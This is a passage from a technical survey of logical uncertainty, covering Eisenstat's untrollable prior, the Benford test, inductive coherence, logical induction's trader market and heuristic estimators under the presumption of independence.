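The adversary can still lower the probability of A, but only by a limited amount. Suppose he has announced "A implies B", and A, B and their negations are equally likely to come next. If A comes first, A is true. If "not A" or "not B" comes first, A is false. If B comes first, the implication no longer matters, and A has an even chance of being true. The probability of A is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, compared with 1/3 after the usual update.

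The difference grows as he announces more implications. Suppose the sentences left to draw are A, B₁, …, B₁₀ and their negations, each with a weight of 1/22. If he has announced that A implies n of the Bs, then averaging over the possible orders gives P(A) = (1 − 2^−(n+1))/(n + 1). The middle column of the table shows the usual update for a reasoner who starts by giving each of the eleven sentences an independent probability of 1/2.

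| Implications announced | P(A) after updating on the implications | P(A) after updating on "this is the next sentence announced" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

The full language contains infinitely many sentences that could serve as Bs, but they cannot push P(A) down to 0. As long as the list settles neither A nor "not A", the next sentence drawn is A with probability at least μ(A), because discarding inconsistent sentences can only raise the chances of those that remain. The same is true of "not A". So whatever the adversary has announced,

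μ(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not A).

For example, if A and "not A" each have a weight of 0.01, P(A) stays between 1% and 99% until the announcements settle the question.

The prior is also computable, unlike Demski's original one. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that this is because the process is nearly certain to settle any given sentence within a number of draws that can be calculated in advance. If A and "not A" each have a weight of 0.001, the chance that A is still unsettled after 5,000 draws is less than 1 in 20,000. A program can therefore calculate how many draws to consider for any required accuracy.

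### Why the order stops mattering

The reasoner's probabilities converge whatever order the theorems come in. If the announcements eventually settle A, P(A) goes to 0 or 1 and stays there. If they never settle it, suppose again that A and "not A" each have a weight of 0.01, and that we want to know when P(A) will stop moving by more than one percentage point.

1. Choose a finite set F of sentences that includes A and "not A" and has a total weight of at least 0.9999. At any time, the process is over 99.5% likely to draw A or "not A" before it draws anything outside F. So the process is very likely to settle A using sentences in F alone.
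2. Each announcement may rule out some combinations of truth values for the sentences in F. There are only finitely many combinations, and none ever comes back, so from some time onwards the announcements rule out no more of them.
3. After that time, the announcements make no difference to draws from F. They can affect A only if the process draws a sentence from outside F first, which has a probability of less than 0.5%. P(A) therefore stays within 0.5 percentage points of a fixed value, and any two later values differ by less than one point.

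A smaller margin requires a larger set F, but the argument is the same. The adversary can still announce surprising consequences of A, but eventually all the new ones lie outside F and have almost no effect.

The limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually learns, not on their order. If she eventually learns every theorem of PA, then in the limit each theorem has probability 1 and each refutable sentence has probability 0, so the limit is coherent. The process then discards exactly the sentences that PA and the rest of the list refute, so the limit is Demski's original prior with PA as its axioms and μ as its draw probabilities. Eisenstat's reasoner approaches this prior by ordinary Bayesian updating, and a program can calculate her probabilities at every step. But no program can calculate how long she must wait to get close to the limit, because the limit is uncomputable.

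### The weights behind the bounds

The bounds on P(A) depend entirely on μ, and nothing in mathematics determines μ. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's March 2018 cartoon version of the argument, pointed out that the bounds guarantee little. Since the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For every other sentence, the bounds would allow an adversary to push the probability below 1% or, by working on its negation, above 99%.

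The same reader objected that the sentences in many infinite families, such as "0 has F", "1 has F" and so on, seem to deserve equal treatment, but their weights have to shrink towards 0. The reasoner is therefore well protected against manipulation on a few members of the family and hardly at all on the rest. Convergence means that the swings in any one sentence's probability eventually die down, but they can be large and last longer than any time computed in advance.

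The bounds also keep her confidence that PA is consistent from ever exceeding 1 minus the weight of "PA is inconsistent", however much mathematics she learns from PA. Sawin and Demski proved that a limit computable prior that gives positive probability to every true Π2 sentence must fall short of certainty on some true Π1 sentence, and "PA is consistent" is one such sentence for her.

She also has a very crude model of where her information comes from. She assumes that each new sentence is a random draw from μ, and no evidence can change this assumption. If an adversary shows her a thousand carefully selected consequences of A, she still expects the next sentence to be a random draw. A participant in the discussion of the illustrated version called this way of avoiding manipulation "a bit cheaty". She also expects every sentence or its negation to be announced eventually, including independent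 ones such as "PA is consistent", which no proof from PA will ever settle.

### Learning more than truth tables

Propositional consistency is too weak a requirement for Eisenstat's reasoner in some ways and too strong in others. It doesn't cover quantifiers, so she has to learn from announcements even that "every number has F" implies "0 has F". But it requires her to see at once whether any combination of "and", "or" and "not" is contradictory, however long. The truth table for a formula with 300 sentence letters has about 2 × 10^90 rows, and the requirement rules out the uncertainty real reasoners can have about whether such a formula can be true.

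*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to let the reasoner learn further rules. The modified version of Demski's prior does this by drawing programs that print endless lists of sentences. Using such programs in Eisenstat's prior would make it uncomputable, because there is no way to know how long to wait for a program to print A. The paper instead proposes drawing programs that inspect a list and accept or reject it within a fixed time. For example, a reasoner who trusts program T could use a rule that rejects any list containing both "T outputs S" and "not S".

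The process keeps a pool of such rules. It drops a rule that takes too long, rejects the theorems announced so far, or rejects both a sentence and its negation as the next entry. If the remaining rules disagree about the next entry, the process chooses at random in proportion to the total weight on each side. Rules that hold for all theorems are never dropped, so the reasoner should come to rely on them as the incorrect ones are removed. The proposal gives only informal reasons for expecting this.

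It also has an unsolved problem when full propositional consistency is replaced with a rule that is easier to compute. One such rule rejects a list only if it contains A, certain other sentences, and the claim that those sentences together imply "not A". A program can check this quickly, but a list that obeys the rule can reach a point where adding either A or "not A" would break it. The process then has to drop the rule, so a reasoner who looks far enough ahead becomes nearly certain that a rule which has held so far will eventually fail. In the illustrated version, Demski still regarded logical induction, which is not exactly Bayesian, as the gold standard.

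## Giving up the fixed prior, 2015 to 2026

Every method so far starts from a prior and updates it on proofs to determine what a reasoner should believe. In 2015 a group around Garrabrant began to study how a reasoner's probabilities should behave as she considers further sentences or thinks for longer, given that a program has limited time to compute each probability. This approach judges her probabilities by how they turn out over time, and no longer requires her to update by Bayes' rule.

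### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) number the sentences of set theory and require a program to give the Nth one a probability within a time limit that depends on N. Their minimum standard uses a sequence of fast-growing powers of 3. The first is 27, the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of 3s with that many levels. Probably nobody will ever know the first digit of the third.

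The first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, so in the long run a fraction log₁₀(1 + 1/d) of them begin with the digit d. This is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. A power of 3 begins with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, and these fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A program passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the nth number in the series beginning with 1 approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

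A uniform prior over the nine possible first digits gives 1/9 instead. If the true frequency is 30.1%, a reasoner who says 1/9 has an average loss of 1.07 bits per sentence, using the −log p measure from Williamson's argument. The average loss is 0.88 bits for saying 0.301 and 1 bit for saying 1/2, so spreading probability evenly over the digits is worse than assigning 1/2 to every sentence. A uniform prior over the fractional part of the logarithm would give the right answer, but someone has to know to use it.

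Programmers could pass this test by writing the number 0.301 into the program. The generalised test therefore covers every list of provable or refutable sentences that looks to fast programs like tosses of a biased coin. More exactly, suppose a fast program of k binary digits picks out sentences from the list. Among the first m it picks, the proportion of theorems must differ from p by less than

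c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is the same for all programs. The margin shrinks as m grows, so no fast program can find an endless sublist with a different frequency. Real coin tosses meet this condition with probability 1. That the first digits in the series also meet it is a conjecture.

The algorithm that passes has to choose which earlier sentences to compare a new sentence with. To judge a candidate probability P for a sentence, it treats every short program Y that accepts the sentence as a possible objection. It then looks for a short program X that answers the objection. X must also accept the sentence, and the proportion of theorems among the earlier sentences that both programs accept must be close to P. The algorithm outputs the P that faces the least serious objection.

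If A is a theorem, the algorithm's probabilities for A, "not not A" and so on tend to 1. If A is independent, Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether these probabilities converge. They also left open whether any program could both pass the generalised test and approach a coherent prior.

### Connections between undecided sentences

*Inductive Coherence* requires a reasoner to respect the logical connections between sentences before she can decide the sentences themselves. The requirements apply to lists of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed to reach the nth sentence grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The proofs may be far longer. A program that produces probabilities in stages is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions.

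1. The probability of a contradiction such as 0 = 1 tends to 0.
2. If each sentence on a list provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence at stage n converges.
3. If exactly one of the nth sentences on three lists is provably true, for every n, their probabilities at stage n add up to 1 in the limit.

The third condition implies that, for a list of theorems, the probability of the nth theorem at stage n tends to 1. This follows from applying the condition to that list together with two lists that repeat "0 = 1". The condition also implies that if the sentences A and B in each place on two lists are provably equivalent, the difference between their probabilities tends to 0, because "not A" completes a set of alternatives with either of them.

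The second condition applies to infinite lists of incompatible sentences, such as "the smallest counterexample is n". Let Dₙ be "there is a counterexample no greater than n". Each Dₙ implies the next, so the condition makes the probability of Dₙ at stage n converge as n grows. The smallest counterexample is n exactly when Dₙ is true and Dₙ₋₁ is false, so the probability of that sentence must tend to 0.

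Garrabrant and colleagues prove that approximations to the version of Demski's prior that draws programs are inductively coherent. But the conditions for inductive coherence may not be enough to give each possible value of a remote digit of pi a probability of 1/10. They make the ten probabilities add up to 1 but don't determine the individual probabilities. When the paper appeared, it was unclear how to combine its approach with the Benford test.

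### Sentences as shares

*Logical Induction* achieves both aims with a single requirement about betting. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each share, and she has to buy or sell at that price. Her price for A's share is her probability for A. A slow process supplies her with theorems. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

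A trader is a program that writes buy and sell orders each day, in time polynomial in the day's number. Orders can depend on prices. For example, the number of shares of A that a trader buys could be 0.6 minus the price of A. A trader's holdings have a value under each labelling of sentences as true or false that truth tables and the theorems released so far allow. A trader exploits the reasoner if its losses under these labellings never exceed some fixed amount, while its gains have no upper limit. A reasoner that no trader exploits is a logical inductor.

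Suppose she always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then and makes 50 cents a day without risk from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 once "A or B" has been proved.

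### How the algorithm finds prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this requirement for any computable supply of theorems. On day n it works as follows.

1. Take the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders.
2. For each whole number b, make a copy of each trader and scale down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars.
3. Combine the copies into one big trader, giving the kth trader's copy with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b).
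4. Search for prices at which the big trader's orders for the day cannot gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true.

Such prices exist because orders have to vary continuously with prices. Suppose a rule raises the price of every share the big trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. If the rule is continuous, it leaves some set of prices unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. At those prices the big trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. For example, if there is only one sentence and the big trader orders 0.7 minus the price in shares, the price settles at 70 cents. If it orders 1.2 minus the price, it wants to buy at any price, so the price goes to $1. The program tries sets of fractions until it finds prices close enough to the fixed point.

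Requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with price also handles sentences about the prices themselves, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A trader that could buy at any price below 50 cents and suddenly switch to selling at 50 would trade at every price. A trader whose orders change continuously makes no trade at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells.

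The big trader gains less than $1 over all days, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. For any given copy, the other copies can lose at most $2 in total after weighting, so the kth trader's copy with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Since this limit is finite for every copy, no trader on the list exploits the reasoner.

### Logical induction and the four tests

Her prices are coherent only in the limit. They converge because a trader could otherwise profit by buying A whenever its price was low and selling whenever it was high. They converge even if a program chooses the theorems to mislead her. Such a program can keep the probabilities swinging forever when a reasoner instead conditions a computable prior on each theorem. If A and B are provably incompatible, the limiting price of "A or B" must equal the sum of their limiting prices, or a trader could profit from the difference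 every day.

She also respects many connections before the limit. Suppose that a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but that PA cannot prove this in general. For large n, her price on day n for "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to $1, and her prices for the three separate outputs add up to about $1. She may have to wait far longer to find out which output is right. (Logical inductors are also inductively coherent.)

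None of this guarantees that her prices are sensible on any particular day. If she set every price to 0 on day 23 and then returned to her usual prices, she would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited profits from one day's mistakes.

Within a single market, the method depends less on language than a uniform prior does. Provably equivalent sentences have the same limiting price, so rewriting a claim in new notation does not change its price in the limit. But the requirement does not fix the limiting price of an independent sentence, so a reasoner who starts with another language, and therefore another list of traders, may reach a different one. The limiting price must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that it is at least C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence. The positive constant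 C depends on the market and on the computer used to measure κ.

The price of A cannot tend to 0. A trader with $1 buys one share of A when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for $1. No proof ever rules out A, so these shares count as an unlimited gain, even though nobody will ever have to pay out on them.

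The method is strongest at learning. One example is a sequence of digits of pi whose positions grow so fast that the reasoner cannot calculate the digits in time. If no strategy based on her prices can pick out a sublist with an unusual share of 7s, her price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. If it stayed near 15 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait until someone had calculated the digit, and sell another, earning about 5 cents per share on average. The same holds for infinite sublists that are easy to describe, so short descriptions do not distort the price as they did in the 90 per cent problem.

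Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, her price on day n for "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) symbols or fewer" tends to $1. But her price for "PA is consistent" stays below $1 for ever, because the sentence is independent. Like Carnap's engineer, she becomes sure of the next case but not of the law. Her prices do, unlike Carnap's weighting, give every consistent law a positive limiting probability. They even give a positive probability to all the infinitely many axioms of set theory being true together.

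A program can calculate each day's prices, which are a finite list of fractions. The limit of these prices is coherent and therefore not computable. As with any limit computable prior over arithmetic, no program can calculate how long the prices take to get close to their limit.

Mercier and colleagues objected in 2026 that a limit is of little use to someone who has to stop and act, and their objection therefore applies here too. But logical induction sets a standard for the whole series of approximations, while most earlier proposals specified only the limit.

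### What the requirement leaves open

The traders can be listed in any order, but the order matters a great deal before the limit. By the bound above, the first trader's copy with a $1 budget can gain at most $12. For the 21st trader, the bound is almost $12.6 million. If only the 21st trader would profit from a certain kind of mistake, at 50 cents a time, the bound allows about 25 million such mistakes. Moving that trader to the top of the list reduces this to 24. Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either order, or to prefer the weights 2^(−k−b) to others.

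Other parts of the design could just as easily be different. Admitting only traders that run in linear time, for example, would make the reasoner faster but less able to detect patterns. Several sets of prices may satisfy step 4, and the program uses the first it finds.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. If the day's orders involve 100 sentences, directly checking one set of prices means going through 2^100 ways of labelling them true or false, and the program may have to check an enormous number of price sets. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and compare their method to Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor, as a theoretical ideal for practical methods to imitate. No one can direct the reasoner to a particular question either, so someone who wants her opinion on whether every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes has to wait while she prices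 everything else.

### The presumption of independence

A logical inductor uses the track records of prediction methods to learn which ones work. Mathematicians also make estimates by argument, without waiting for a track record. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn this practice into a precise method.

One of their examples is the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many primes x for which x + 2 is also prime. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If whether x is prime is independent of whether x + 2 is, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². This suggests about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, though there are actually four. The expected number of pairs grows without limit as N increases, so treating the pairs as independent of each other too gives the conjecture a probability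 of 1.

The same argument gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime. That probability drops to 0 once one notices that either x or x + 1 is even. For x and x + 2, the known corrections only raise the expected number of pairs by about 30%. A Bayesian could never revise a probability from 1 to 0, but in this method a probability of 1 means only that no argument considered so far leaves room for doubt.

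Maximum entropy also multiplies the probabilities of two sentences when no connection between them is known, as in the example where 0.8 and 0.3 gave 0.24. Christiano and colleagues want a rule that also covers the case where someone points out a connection. They look for a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. A sentence counts as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false.

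The estimator should estimate constants correctly, add estimates consistently and respect proofs. Irrelevant arguments should not affect its estimates, nor should the order or repetition of arguments. It should also multiply the estimates for two quantities when no argument connects them. In 2022 the three knew of no estimator with all these properties.

Simple candidates fail in the same ways as earlier proposals. One estimates a quantity as the midpoint between its best proven upper and lower bounds. If nobody has proved anything about the sentences A and B, each of the four combinations of their truth values gets probability 1/2, so the total is 2 instead of 1. Another candidate treats "every number has F" as a very long conjunction and multiplies the probabilities of its parts. This gives almost every general claim a default probability of 0, much as coin tossing did for the claim that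 a relation is symmetric.

Fermat's last theorem shows how the revisions should work. Under the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance of a solution. Checking the case where a is 6 and b is no larger lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another solution, so the cases are not independent, and allowing for this lowers the chance to 1.4%. Two corrections for how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 2.2%. After a modest number of further checks, the method gives a 99.99% chance that there is no solution.

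For n = 3, the method initially assigns probability 1 to the existence of a solution, but none exists. An identity turns any solution into a larger one, and a more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Ruling out small solutions therefore lowers the probability from 1 to 0.

The main difficulty is combining several known connections. Christiano and colleagues study this in logical circuits, where each gate computes something like "and" or "or" from earlier values. In one small circuit with three random inputs, treating all the gates as independent gives a 30/64 probability, about 47%, that the output is 1. The true probability is 25%, and the estimate is too high because two of the gates share an input. If the reasoner knows how each pair of gates is related, she could choose the most even distribution that fits those relationships.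 But a circuit with 300 gates has 2^300 combinations of values, and she may not know which are possible. A general estimator that Christiano and colleagues tried often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

They do not require every argument to improve the estimate. A correct argument can make it less accurate, as correct theorems did for Manfred's robot, and someone who chooses correct arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

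Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the unsolved number theory problems listed on Wikipedia. A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when first given such an argument, but it would eventually learn to rely on arguments that predicted well.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. If a reasoner estimates a quantity at 10 but expects that estimate to be too low by 2 on average, she should have estimated 12. The paper also states a "no-coincidence principle", that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. This principle is more modest than Gödel's hope, because a heuristic argument can make a sentence plausible without settling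 it.
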